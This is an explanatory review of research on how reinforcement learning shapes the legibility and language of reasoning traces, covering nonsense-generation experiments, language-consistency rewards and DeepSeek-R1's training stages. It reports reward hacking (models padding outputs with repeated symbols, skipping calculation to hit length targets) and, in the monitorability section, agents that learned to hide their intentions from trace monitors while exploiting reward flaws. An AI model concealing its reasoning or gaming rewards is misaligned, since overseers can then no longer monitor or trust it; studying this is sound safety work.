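### Attempts to produce nonsense

None of these runs produced anything like the garbled text that Jose collected from R1. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a project from the autumn 2025 round of SPAR, an AI safety research programme, set out to create models with unreadable reasoning that the researchers could study. They used GRPO to train two distilled versions of R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and varied the sampling temperature, KL penalty and response length.

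Higher temperatures make unlikely tokens more common. At temperature $T$, the sampler raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. The effect can be abrupt because a model chooses among so many tokens. If the obvious next token has a probability of 99.9% and the remaining 0.1% is spread evenly over 100,000 others, the sampler picks one of the others about 7% of the time at a temperature of 1.3 and about 32% of the time at 1.5.

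The results had a similarly sharp threshold. On GSM8K, the researchers combined a temperature of 1.5 with an entropy bonus, an extra reward for less predictable text. In various runs, the model wrote more and more nonsense while its accuracy rose or held steady. With a temperature of 1.3, or without the bonus, it wrote little or no nonsense. In one response about saving for a phone, programming terms and fragments of several languages interrupted the sentences, but the arithmetic and the answer were correct.

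At such a high temperature, sampling itself produces some of the nonsense. To find out whether the model had also learned to write it, the researchers trained another model at a temperature of 1.5 on about 64,000 problems from Big-Math, a larger collection, and sampled from it at a temperature of 1. Some nonsense remained, even though this run had no entropy bonus. They do not know why GSM8K seemed to require the bonus and Big-Math did not. One possibility is that the model first learns to concentrate its probabilities, which counteracts the high temperature, and only later learns to work around the stray tokens.

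Some of the same odd tokens, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared in separate runs with different random seeds. This suggests that the starting model favoured certain tokens, since chance alone would probably have produced different ones each time. After reading the traces, the researchers judged that the nonsense did not contribute to the reasoning, because the legible parts contained all the necessary steps, but they did not test this by removing the nonsense. One reader of the project expects that with longer training a model would start to make some use of such tokens because they are there.

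The researchers also reversed the KL penalty to reward the model for moving away from its reference. Many models still solved the problem in clear language, then added hundreds of repeated symbols or copies of the boxed answer, which was an easy way to earn the extra reward without putting the answer at risk. At a temperature of 0.3, models often stayed fully legible even with the reversed penalty. Little can be inferred from these runs about DeepSeek's penalty, which had the opposite sign, and they don't show whether a stronger penalty would have kept R1-Zero readable.

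Length targets are more realistic, since developers do train models to use fewer tokens. The researchers penalized the model for missing a target length, hoping that a tight target would make it compress its reasoning. With a target of 50 tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model instead learned to hit the target by largely giving up calculation. Asked how far one runner beat another, it filled the space by writing "The result is 14 meters" twice, when the correct answer was 56. In another run, the researchers lowered the target gradually, and responses shrank to about 180 tokens. The text was still generally legible, but accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%.

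Requiring more text than a model needs may be riskier. With a target of 500 tokens, the model sometimes invented a second problem to fill the space. A commenter on the project described training Qwen3-4B to forecast events, a task so hard that the model's traces kept getting shorter. When he penalised traces outside a range around 1,000 tokens, the language became strange, and a higher target produced complete gibberish. His account is anecdotal because he had deleted the logs, but it fits the idea that nonsense can serve as harmless filler.

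The researchers call the high temperature somewhat unrealistic and note that developers don't typically add an entropy bonus to GRPO. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero at a temperature of 1. The runs show that a small model can learn to write nonsense and still solve problems, but they aren't evidence that ordinary training usually produces this behavior.

### Worked examples before reinforcement learning

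A trace can also be clear English but contain nothing useful. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on a number puzzle called futoshiki ended up writing only "reasoning process here" as its trace, a placeholder it had copied from its instructions.

To score the causal importance of a trace, the researchers cut it after each token $k$ and calculate $p_k$, the probability that the model then gives to its eventual answer. With the full trace of $T$ tokens, this probability is $p_T$. The score is

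$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T),$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two probabilities are and is zero when they are equal. A model that is already certain of its answer before it writes anything scores close to zero, however good the trace looks.

To test sufficiency, the researchers delete the answer from the trace and ask GPT-4o-mini to work it out twice, once with the question and once without. The trace passes if both attempts give the same answer. The test is lenient because a trace can pass without including every step.

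When a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters was rewarded only for its answers, the causal importance of its written reasoning fell on 19 of 40 tasks, and the sufficiency of that reasoning fell on 17. On tasks where both scores ended below 0.15, a model trained to answer without written reasoning did about as well, so the reasoning was not needed for those tasks.

They then chose eight tasks on which both scores had been close to zero. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a small number of traces by OpenAI's o3-mini, which they had asked to explain each solution as if teaching a student. The fine-tuning covered the reasoning but not the final answers. The table gives approximate scores after reinforcement learning.

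| Example traces | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Without examples, sufficiency started at about 0.2 and fell during reinforcement learning. After as few as two examples, it gradually rose under the same reward. Final accuracy also improved, from about 0.3 without examples to between 0.5 and 0.63 with the larger sets. A likely reason is that the examples taught the model to solve these tasks through written steps. Once the answer depends on those steps, a mistake in them lowers the reward, so rewarding correct answers also helps preserve the quality of the reasoning.

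This is the most direct evidence in these studies that a small supervised stage can change how later reinforcement learning affects a trace. However, the examples improved both the model's method and its explanations, so the experiment does not separate the two. Adding either score to the reward was another remedy, and it raised both scores while leaving accuracy about the same.

### From small models to large ones

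Some of these findings follow from the mathematics of training and do not depend on a model's size. For example, an objective that divides by output length discourages each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one. The selection effect that Barzdukas and colleagues describe also appeared over a wide range of sizes. In a simpler version of their experiment, models announced one of two names instead of reasoning in one of two languages. Training on one name reduced accuracy on the other to zero in models with between 1 and 27 billion parameters. The researchers had planted the effect in each case, so its persistence does not show that large models develop such links unaided.

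How far a model drifts is harder to predict. Llama's move to English depended on its being much better in English than in Ukrainian, and a larger model might have a smaller gap. R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English, and Park and colleagues found almost no drift with those languages, their closest match to R1-Zero. But R1-Zero trained for far longer and on much harder problems, and Qwen abandoned Korean only after longer training with harder material. The small models also tended to replace one language with another, while R1-Zero switched languages within a trace, and the two behaviors could have different causes.

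The choice of task can even reverse a result. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* found that on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, reinforcement learning alone raised causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, so the model had much to learn from these problems. Model size also mattered. On the original tasks, most traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with low scores, while a 7-billion-parameter model ended with higher sufficiency on more of the tasks. A large model trained on difficult mathematics, such as R1-Zero, may therefore keep more useful reasoning than the results from small models suggest.

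The starting models also limit the comparison. Of these groups, only Liu and colleagues started from models that had not gone through supervised training, and they measured length and accuracy, not readability. A closer test of R1-Zero's training would run the same reinforcement learning several times from a single base model, with and without a supervised stage, and measure language and legibility throughout.

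## Adding language and format terms to the reward

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever raises the reward, so the most direct way to stop a model from mixing languages is to make language part of the reward. DeepSeek did this when training DeepSeek-R1, and others have tried smaller bonuses and stricter rules. Traces mostly stay in one language under such rewards, but accuracy has often fallen, and in one set of experiments a model began to repeat itself much more.

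### The share of words in the target language

DeepSeek's language-consistency reward is the share of words in the reasoning trace that are in the target language:

$$r_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}.$$

*DeepSeek-R1* adds the fraction of the reasoning trace that is in the target language directly to the other rewards. This fraction excludes the final answer. If a correct answer earns 1, a trace entirely in the target language earns the same amount.

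The formula does not specify how to count words, which matters for Chinese because it has no spaces between them. The earlier trace about a train journey, "From 14:10 to 16:10 是两个小时, plus 35 minutes, so 2 h 35 min", has seven English words if "h" and "min" count. A program that splits text at spaces counts one Chinese word, so the English share is 0.88. A program that treats each Chinese character as a word counts five, so the share is 0.58.

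The four outputs that illustrated the accuracy and format rewards also show what the new term changes. Suppose 60% of the words in the mixed-language output are in the target language, as are all the words in the other three.

| Output | Accuracy and format | Language | Total | Advantage before | Advantage now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, in one language, with tags | 2 | 1.0 | 3.0 | +1 | +1.41 |
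| Correct, in mixed languages, with tags | 2 | 0.6 | 2.6 | +1 | +0.47 |
| Wrong, but readable, with tags | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1 | −0.94 |
| Correct and readable, but without tags | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1 | −0.94 |

Training still makes the correct mixed output more likely, but only a third as strongly as it does the clean one. The mixed output's advantage is positive only while worse outputs keep the group's mean below 2.6. Above that, training makes it less likely.

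If all four outputs are correct and tagged, and their language shares are 1, 1, 0.6 and 0.6, the totals are 3.0, 3.0, 2.6 and 2.6, which give advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Language alone determines this update, and the model would have learned nothing from this group without the language term. The size of the difference does not matter in such a group because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so shares of 1, 1, 0.99 and 0.99 would produce the same four advantages. The language term can therefore have a strong effect on training even for questions that the model already solves every time.

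Where accuracy varies, the size of the difference does matter. In the simplified account of how a habit spreads, mixing became more common if mixed outputs earned more on average than clean ones. Let $a$ and $b$ be those two averages before language counts, and let $s$ be the average language share of the mixed outputs. The difference that drives the habit is now

$$(a - b) - (1 - s).$$

If $s$ is 0.6, mixing languages has to raise accuracy by more than 40 percentage points to increase the expected reward. If $s$ is 0.98, it has to raise accuracy by only a little more than two points. The reward therefore discourages long foreign passages much more strongly than an occasional foreign word. This would fit the count by Li and colleagues, in which DeepSeek-R1 switched languages often but mostly for a word or two.

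DeepSeek tested the term on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that had learned from the same clean examples as R1 and that also mixed languages during reinforcement learning. Language consistency declined gradually during training without the term but held steady with it. Adding the term left scores on a mathematics benchmark about the same and slightly lowered scores on a coding benchmark. DeepSeek accepted this drop because people find consistent traces more readable.

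DeepSeek published these results as curves and reports no repeated runs, so the small loss in coding could be due to chance. If the loss is real, it may be partly because reasoning about code is full of English names and keywords, which would lower the language score of a trace meant to be in Chinese unless the scoring program removed them first. The test also started from a model already trained on clean examples, so it shows that the language term can preserve consistency, but not whether adding it to R1-Zero's own training would have been enough.

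### Format rules that a base model cannot follow

A format term can do more harm. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning directly to ten base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, using roughly 8,000 mathematics problems at a time. Their usual reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of format. For comparison, they also trained models under a strict rule that gave −1 to any response that didn't follow the required format, such as putting the answer in a box.

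Under the strict rule, Llama-3.1-8B's responses quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate, and training collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format from the start, but later in training its accuracy fell and its reasoning became much shorter.

Zeng and colleagues explain that the penalty punishes correct answers from models that cannot yet follow the format. In a hypothetical group of eight outputs, two are correct but unboxed, one is wrong but boxed, and five are wrong and unboxed. The plain accuracy reward gives each correct output an advantage of about +1.73. Under the strict rule, the boxed wrong answer earns 0 and the other seven outputs earn −1. The boxed wrong answer then has an advantage of about +2.65, while the two correct outputs have about −0.38, the same as the five unboxed wrong ones. The model therefore learns from this group to box its answers, but not to solve the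 problem correctly.

The penalty does harm because a missing box cancels the credit for a correct answer. Its negative value doesn't matter in itself, since GRPO subtracts the group's mean and adding 1 to every reward would leave the advantages unchanged. DeepSeek's format reward for R1-Zero was milder, at least if its checking program could still find an answer when the tags were missing. The explanation also fits Llama better than Qwen, which already followed the format when training began, so it is less clear why Qwen declined later.

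The researchers recommend keeping answers checkable while leaving the model free to explore. But with the plain accuracy reward, Mistral-7B-v0.1 produced what Zeng and colleagues call "incoherent, mixed-language gibberish". Many of its responses ran to the length limit, while most of the other models reached the limit in fewer than 5% of responses. Mistral's accuracy on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K still rose from 21.2% to 75.0%.

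This is a direct report of garbled, mixed-language text from RL-only training of a small base model, and the researchers had not raised the sampling temperature to provoke it. They based the report on reading the responses and did not count how many were affected. Problem difficulty may have contributed, because the same model did worse as they gave it harder problems, and on the hardest set its responses grew longer without becoming more accurate.

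### Mistral's small bonus

The French company Mistral used an equally strict format rule and reports no such collapse. *Magistral* (2025), the report on its first reasoning models, describes Magistral Medium as trained with reinforcement learning alone. Unlike R1-Zero, however, it started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions, Mistral Medium 3 Instruct. A model that nearly always produces the required tags and box loses little reward under such a rule.

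An output that breaks Mistral's format earns 0, and the program checks nothing further. An output that follows the format earns 0.1, plus 0.9 if the answer is correct. It earns another 0.1 if the problem, the trace and the final answer are all in the same language. Outputs close to the length limit lose up to 0.1.

A program removes formulas and code, then identifies the language of each of the three parts with a classifier called fastText. Mistral also translated 10% of its English problems into French, Spanish, Italian, German, Chinese and Russian, and used the system prompt to instruct the model to write its thoughts and summary in the language of the task.

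Mistral added these measures because outputs in its preliminary runs often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. *Magistral* describes the text as coherent but undesirable for users. Earlier instruction training evidently does not stop a model from mixing languages during reinforcement learning.

Unlike DeepSeek's word share, Mistral's bonus covers the final answer as well as the trace. A classifier assigns one language to a whole text, so a French trace with a few English words could still earn the full bonus. Moving the whole trace into another language would lower the reward by 1 under DeepSeek's scheme but by only 0.1 under Mistral's. Under Mistral's, the switch would therefore raise the total reward if it improved accuracy by more than about 11 percentage points.

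Mistral's version of GRPO keeps this difference small by subtracting the mean of each group but dividing by the standard deviation of a much larger batch. In a group where every answer is correct and half the outputs miss the language bonus, each reward lies only 0.05 from the mean, compared with 0.45 in a group where half the answers are correct and all the outputs earn the bonus. DeepSeek's method would give both groups advantages of +1 and −1.

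*Magistral* reports that these changes were enough to make the model follow the user's language with little switching while maintaining its reasoning performance. It gives no measure of language consistency, and its experiments on individual training choices do not include a run without the bonus. On translated versions of the 2024 AIME, Magistral Medium's accuracy ranged from 63.7% in Chinese to 69.3% in Spanish, compared with 73.6% in English. Mistral suggests that the language constraint may be responsible for the lower scores, but adds that the starting model lost a similar amount in other languages. The scores therefore don't show how much the bonus reduced accuracy, if at all.

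### A stricter reward for reasoning in five languages

In *R3S*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison for small models, training three models with up to 4 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. They trained each model once with a reward for correct answers only, once with an added bonus of 0.1 for staying in the question's language, modelled on Mistral's, and once with their own method, R3S. The table gives averages over the five languages on MMATH, a set of problems that includes MATH500 and two years of the AIME.

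| Model | Training | Correct | Trace in the question's language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Accuracy only | 41.9% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Accuracy and bonus | 32.0% | 81.0% | 24.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | R3S | 36.2% | 99.9% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy only | 48.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy and bonus | 36.7% | 99.9% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | R3S | 47.4% | 100.0% | 47.4% |
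| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy only | 63.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy and bonus | 55.6% | 99.9% | 55.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | R3S | 63.7% | 100.0% | 63.7% |

With a reward for accuracy alone, the models reasoned almost entirely in English. The bonus changed that completely in the two Qwen3 models, but lowered their accuracy by 11.4 and 7.4 points. Mistral stated that performance held up in Magistral Medium, but it did not in these far smaller models. Similarly, Park and colleagues found a smaller gain when they kept Llama reasoning in Ukrainian.

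The 1.5-billion-parameter model abandoned Korean despite the bonus. It answered 38.9% of the Korean questions correctly, but none of those correct answers came with Korean reasoning. The size of the bonus may partly explain this. Abandoning Korean increases the total reward if it raises accuracy by more than 10 points, and even the R3S version of this model reached only 26.2% when it reasoned in Korean. By the same calculation, the model should have abandoned Japanese too, since the version trained only for accuracy answered 40.6% of the Japanese questions correctly. Instead, it kept to Japanese and reached 22.7%. The researchers had fine-tuned this model on reasoning in the target languages before reinforcement learning, so perhaps it rarely wrote English answers to Japanese questions and the reward had little English to strengthen.

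R3S changes both the training tasks and the reward. The model first tries each English problem six times. If it succeeds at least twice, it writes four translations of the problem, and a translation earns a reward if the model can solve it at least once while reasoning in English. The model then practices reasoning in the target language on these verified translations. If it fails all six attempts at a translated problem, it tries again in the target language with the first 200 or so tokens of a correct English solution as a hint. With these hints, the two Qwen3 models solved about 70–80% of the problems they had failed.

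For reasoning in the target language, a correct answer earns 1 only if the output also passes checks on language, format and repetition. A wrong answer that passes the checks earns 0.1. Everything else earns 0. The same four outputs earn very different rewards under the three designs, assuming that the classifiers notice the mixed language:

| Output | DeepSeek | Mistral | R3S |
|---|---|---|---|
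| Correct, in one language, with tags | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Correct, in mixed languages, with tags | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Wrong, but readable, with tags | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Correct and readable, but without tags | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |

Only R3S gives the correct mixed-language output a lower advantage than the wrong one. The mixed-language output's advantage is about −0.65, compared with −0.42 for the wrong answer, so training makes the mixed-language output less likely from the start. This is as strict as the rule that made Llama collapse in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, but here the models already had some training in following instructions or reasoning.

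The strict reward may not explain why R3S is more accurate. On Qwen3-1.7B, training on translation and reasoning together, without the check for solvable English problems or the hints, reached 44.1%. Adding the check raised this to 45.8%, adding the hints raised it to 46.5%, and adding both raised it to 47.4%. None of these runs isolates the reward's effect, so the 7.4-point gap between the bonus run and the simplest combined run could come from the translation training, the reward or both.

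The bonus also made repetition worse. On AIME problems, Qwen3-1.7B fell into repetition in 3.8% of responses after training for accuracy alone and in 30.7% after training with the bonus. On the easier MATH500 problems, the rate rose from 1.0% to 6.9%. Repetition probably increased because the model was now working through hard problems in languages it handled less well. R3S kept repetition to 9.8% on the AIME problems. Its reward gives no credit to outputs that repeat a run of 20 tokens or contain the same long line six or more times.

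The bonus also hurt performance on English questions. Qwen3-4B answered 65.8% of them correctly while reasoning in English after training for accuracy alone, but only 39.7% after training with the bonus. R3S, which continues to train on English problems, reached 68.8%.

### Tidy reasoning and informative reasoning

Any reward calculated from the trace may make the trace less useful for detecting misbehaviour, and accuracy scores cannot show whether this has happened. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that checking a model's trace for misbehaviour can be far more effective than checking only its actions and outputs. This works only if the trace reveals what the model is doing. A model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to write tidier text that reveals less. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, agents under strong pressure of this kind learned to hide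 their intentions while continuing to exploit flaws in the reward.

OpenAI therefore tries to keep its graders, the models that score outputs during training, away from the trace. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, OpenAI reaffirms its commitment not to apply "optimization pressure" directly to the traces of its frontier reasoning models.

In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI discloses that graders saw the reasoning traces of some recent models during training, contrary to its policy. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It kept its policy against grading traces because it expects that enough pressure from grading would make them less informative. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research mostly agreed in *A review of “Investigating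 the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, and noted that Anthropic had also graded traces by accident.

Read literally, OpenAI's commitment would also rule out DeepSeek's word share, even though a word share constrains very little of what a trace contains. An English trace that admits to cheating on a test and one that conceals it both score 1, so the term does not seem to encourage concealment, unlike a grader that lowers the reward whenever a trace mentions cheating.

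The term also doesn't measure content, which limits how much it can improve readability. "16:45, ten off, back two, hold 35, yes, joined" is entirely English and scores 1, as does a placeholder such as "reasoning process here". A model can raise its score without removing any foreign words by adding English filler. For example, adding 300 words of filler to a trace with 60 English words and 40 Chinese ones would raise the English share from 0.6 to 0.9. The model could also leave out the steps it would have written in Chinese, which would make the trace more consistent but harder to follow. DeepSeek does not report either behaviour, but its measure of consistency would not detect them.

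Rewarding the content of the trace more directly does not clearly help. Liu, Wang and colleagues also tested M-Thinker, which rewards a trace in the target language for agreeing with one in English, as scored by another model. On Qwen3-1.7B, agreement fell from 0.930 to 0.923 after training with M-Thinker, but rose to 0.947 after training with R3S, which does not reward agreement. The researchers suggest that agreement was already too high for the reward to distinguish good outputs from bad ones. The differences are small and come from one model. M-Thinker also had the highest repetition rate on the AIME problems, at 44.4%.

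Instead of rewarding the trace, a developer could instruct the model how to write it. OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models on such instructions, for example to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. The frontier models complied in 0.1% to 15.4% of traces. Compliance fell by more than a factor of ten as a version of the open model OLMo-3-7B learned mathematics through RL-only training. OpenAI welcomes this weakness because a model that cannot reshape its trace on request is probably also less able to disguise it, but it is a drawback for readability. Language may be easier to control than letter case, since the Qwen model in *LANG* mostly kept to the question's language when told to, though it became less accurate.

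## DeepSeek-R1's four training stages, with results at each

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1 with a reward for consistent language, but such a reward can't make an obscure step clear or add an explanation to a bare answer. DeepSeek combined it with several other corrections. Training had four stages. The first was a small round of supervised fine-tuning, called the cold start. The second was reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, the third was a much larger round of supervised fine-tuning, and the fourth was reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek tested the model after each stage, and *DeepSeek-R1* calls the three intermediate versions Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

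Correcting R1-Zero's side effects cost less than training R1-Zero itself. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, training R1-Zero took about 101,000 GPU hours, while training R1 took 41,000 and creating its supervised data took another 5,000. At the $2 per GPU hour that DeepSeek assumes, R1-Zero cost $202,000, and R1 and its data cost $92,000. But R1's first examples came from R1-Zero, so a developer repeating the whole process would have to pay for both.

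### The cold start

DeepSeek gathered thousands of reasoning questions and sampled several outputs for each from R1-Zero at a temperature of 1. A program kept only outputs with a correct answer and a readable format. It used a symbolic algebra library to compare mathematical answers, and rules to detect repetition and language mixing. DeepSeek-V3, the company's chat model built on the same base model as R1-Zero, then rewrote the remaining outputs.

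Annotators rewrote some of the traces in more natural, conversational prose. A language model then rewrote others, using these as examples, and annotators checked the results. DeepSeek preferred traces that began by making sense of the problem, then reasoned in detail in the first person, with reflection and checking throughout. DeepSeek says its motivation was mainly product design.

The repetition rules removed loops, and the mixing filter removed traces that alternated between languages. DeepSeek also instructed V3 to translate each trace into the language of its question. This would fix any foreign words that had passed the filter, as well as traces the filter might not catch because they were entirely in the wrong language, such as Chinese for an English question. The rewriting dealt with reasoning that was in one language but hard to follow.

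R1-Zero's final answers gave only the result, so V3 wrote new ones from the question and the trace. Each was a well-formatted solution that showed the key steps in the language of the question. The prompt prohibited V3 from adding any reasoning or conclusion that was missing from the trace. Without this restriction, the examples could have taught the model to justify its answers with arguments it had never used.

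Checking programs for correctness took more work, because the programming contest sites that supplied the problems don't publish their tests. DeepSeek collected 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote programs to generate test inputs. DeepSeek kept only the tests that every known correct solution passed and that exposed faults in known incorrect ones. V3 wrote the responses to very easy questions, such as 1 + 1, using a few short examples to keep its answers concise.

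The first version of DeepSeek's report says the cold start was also meant to avoid the unstable early phase of reinforcement learning from a base model. It claims that examples designed by people led to better performance than R1-Zero's. The later version is more cautious, acknowledging that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential "beyond the limitations of current human priors", which the rewriting could remove.

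### Reinforcement learning on reasoning

Dev1, the result of the cold start, then went through the same kind of reinforcement learning as R1-Zero until its performance on reasoning tasks levelled off. The training questions again came from mathematics, programming, science and logic.

A cold start that reduces bad habits should slow their return during reinforcement learning. In the simplified account of how a habit spreads, the push toward mixing languages is proportional to $p(1-p)(a-b)$, where $p$ is the share of mixed outputs and $a-b$ is their advantage in reward. If the cold start had cut mixing from 10% of outputs to 1%, the initial push would have been about a ninth as strong for the same reward advantage, but it would still have been toward more mixing.

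*DeepSeek-R1* reports that traces again often mixed languages during this stage, particularly when the training questions were in more than one language, and that DeepSeek introduced the language-consistency reward in response. Clean examples alone were therefore not enough to keep the traces in one language.

This stage rewarded consistent language, but no part of the reward measured whether the reasoning was clear. The outputs that DeepSeek found chaotic came from Dev2, the version this stage produced, so rewarding consistent language was not enough to keep the reasoning reliably readable.

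### Rejection sampling and a second start from the base model

DeepSeek next used Dev2 to generate training data for its successor through rejection sampling, which means producing several responses to each question and keeping only those that pass a set of checks. The checks removed incorrect responses, as well as traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code.

The questions now included some that no simple rule could score. V3 judged these by comparing the output with a reference answer. The judging prompt required both the reasoning and the conclusion to agree with the reference. This was stricter than the accuracy reward, which ignored the reasoning.

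DeepSeek kept about 600,000 reasoning examples and added about 200,000 on other subjects, such as writing, factual questions, translation and role-playing. Many of the added examples came from V3's training data. The exact counts differ slightly, and the last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Subject | Examples | Average tokens | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 56% |
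| Programming | 211,129 | 7,436 | 36% |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 6% |

General examples make up 22% of all examples but only 6% of the tokens, because they are much shorter. They are the part of the data meant to correct R1-Zero's weakness in writing and open-ended questions. If each token counted equally toward the loss, they provided only a small share of the training signal.

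Some of the general examples also have reasoning traces, which V3 was instructed to write. It had to keep paragraphs short, use a conversational tone without technical formatting, and begin by considering who the user was and what they needed, stated or not. In one example, a user asks for a short poem that ends with a line about tentacles, and the trace sets out a theme, a rhyme scheme and a twist before the poem begins. Simple messages such as "hello" got no trace. Annotators checked the results, and DeepSeek found that such traces helped the model identify format requirements and what users wanted.

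The language-consistency reward makes a mixed trace somewhat less likely than a clean one, while a filter removes it from the data altogether. But a filter can also leave some questions with no usable examples. Suppose a model writes eight outputs per question, and a quarter of its correct outputs fail the readability checks. For a question it solves 40% of the time, the chance of getting at least one usable example falls only from 98% to 94%. For a question it solves 5% of the time, the chance falls from 34% to 26%. The loss is greater if correct solutions to hard questions fail the checks more often than average.

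DeepSeek then fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base, not Dev2, on the 800,000 examples for two to three epochs (passes through the data) to produce Dev3. Dev3 therefore had none of the parameter changes that reinforcement learning had made to Dev2. Only the text that had passed the filters carried over, so a habit that appeared in none of the examples would have to develop again from the base model's own tendencies.

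The distilled models were fine-tuned only on these 800,000 examples, so their results show the effect of the data alone. DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps, after which it solved 47.0% of the 2024 AIME problems. The same base model solved 72.6% after fine-tuning on the examples. The comparison favors fine-tuning because the examples came from a far larger model, but it shows that training on filtered text can transfer most of what a model has learned through reinforcement learning.

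The filter was less successful with language. Li and colleagues found that this distilled model switched languages in more of the Chinese problems than its base model did. If the filter had removed every trace with a switch, fine-tuning should have made switching rarer. DeepSeek gives no threshold for the filter, but it most likely let through Chinese traces with an occasional English word.

### Reinforcement learning for helpfulness and safety

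In the last stage, DeepSeek trained Dev3 with reinforcement learning for 1,700 steps, using rule-based rewards for reasoning questions as before. In the final 400 steps, it added general questions and scores from reward models. It had chosen not to use reward models for R1-Zero.

The preferences used to train the helpfulness reward model came from V3, and only indirectly from people. For each pair of responses, V3 wrote its own answer to the question, then judged which response was more helpful, relevant and concise, on a scale from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better". DeepSeek repeated each comparison with the order of the responses randomised, and kept pairs with a clear difference. It also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses so that the reward model would not learn to favour long ones.

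The helpfulness score covered only the final answer, because DeepSeek wanted to judge what the user receives and interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. This scoring corrects bare or unhelpful answers but does not reward a clearer reasoning trace. A second reward model scored the safety of the whole response, including the trace, which puts the kind of pressure on reasoning that OpenAI tries to avoid.

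DeepSeek also lowered the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7 because it found that higher temperatures led to incoherent text at this stage. If the obvious next token has a probability of 90% and a stray one has 1%, the obvious token is 90 times as likely at a temperature of 1 and about 620 times as likely at 0.7. Stray tokens then seldom appear in the sampled text, so training seldom reinforces them when the answer is correct. The new setting was close to the 0.6 that DeepSeek used for its benchmark tests.

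DeepSeek limited the reward models to 400 steps to guard against reward hacking. In an earlier run of about 700 steps with the helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while the language model's accuracy on Codeforces problems fell. DeepSeek attributes the decline to flaws in the reward model.

The chart is consistent with reward hacking but doesn't prove it. Codeforces scores measure programming, and a model trained to please users could become worse at programming even if its reward measured helpfulness perfectly. To confirm reward hacking, DeepSeek would have had to show that people did not prefer the later responses, even though those responses earned higher rewards. Either way, longer training with this reward damaged the reasoning ability built up in earlier stages.

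DeepSeek lists reward hacking among the limits of its method. A rule can reliably score a mathematical answer, but no reward is as reliable for writing. For tasks like writing, DeepSeek used supervised examples and a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. A reward for readable reasoning would have the same problem, because another model would have to judge the reasoning and could make mistakes that the model being trained would learn to exploit.

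After safety training, R1 scored 63.7% on a Chinese test of factual knowledge, below V3's 68.0%. DeepSeek attributes this mainly to refusals that R1 learned in that training, and estimates that it would otherwise have scored above 70%. Without an external filter, R1 still gave unsafe responses to 25.2% of questions on DeepSeek's own safety test, compared with 17.6% for V3. When the questions included instructions designed to get around safety training, the rates were 85.9% for R1 and 36.4% for V3.

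### Scores after each stage

In the table below, IF-Eval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about the form of its response. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often GPT-4 Turbo prefers a model's answer to a baseline answer, adjusted for length. AIME is a mathematics contest, and CNMO is China's national mathematics olympiad for high school students. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions. The last two rows show results on programming problems from LiveCodeBench.

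| | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest stage | RL only | Cold start | First RL stage | Second SFT stage | Second RL stage |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
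| LiveCodeBench, medium | 58.8 | 73.3 | 81.8 | 81.4 | 83.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 17.1 | 23.2 | 30.4 | 33.2 | 34.4 |

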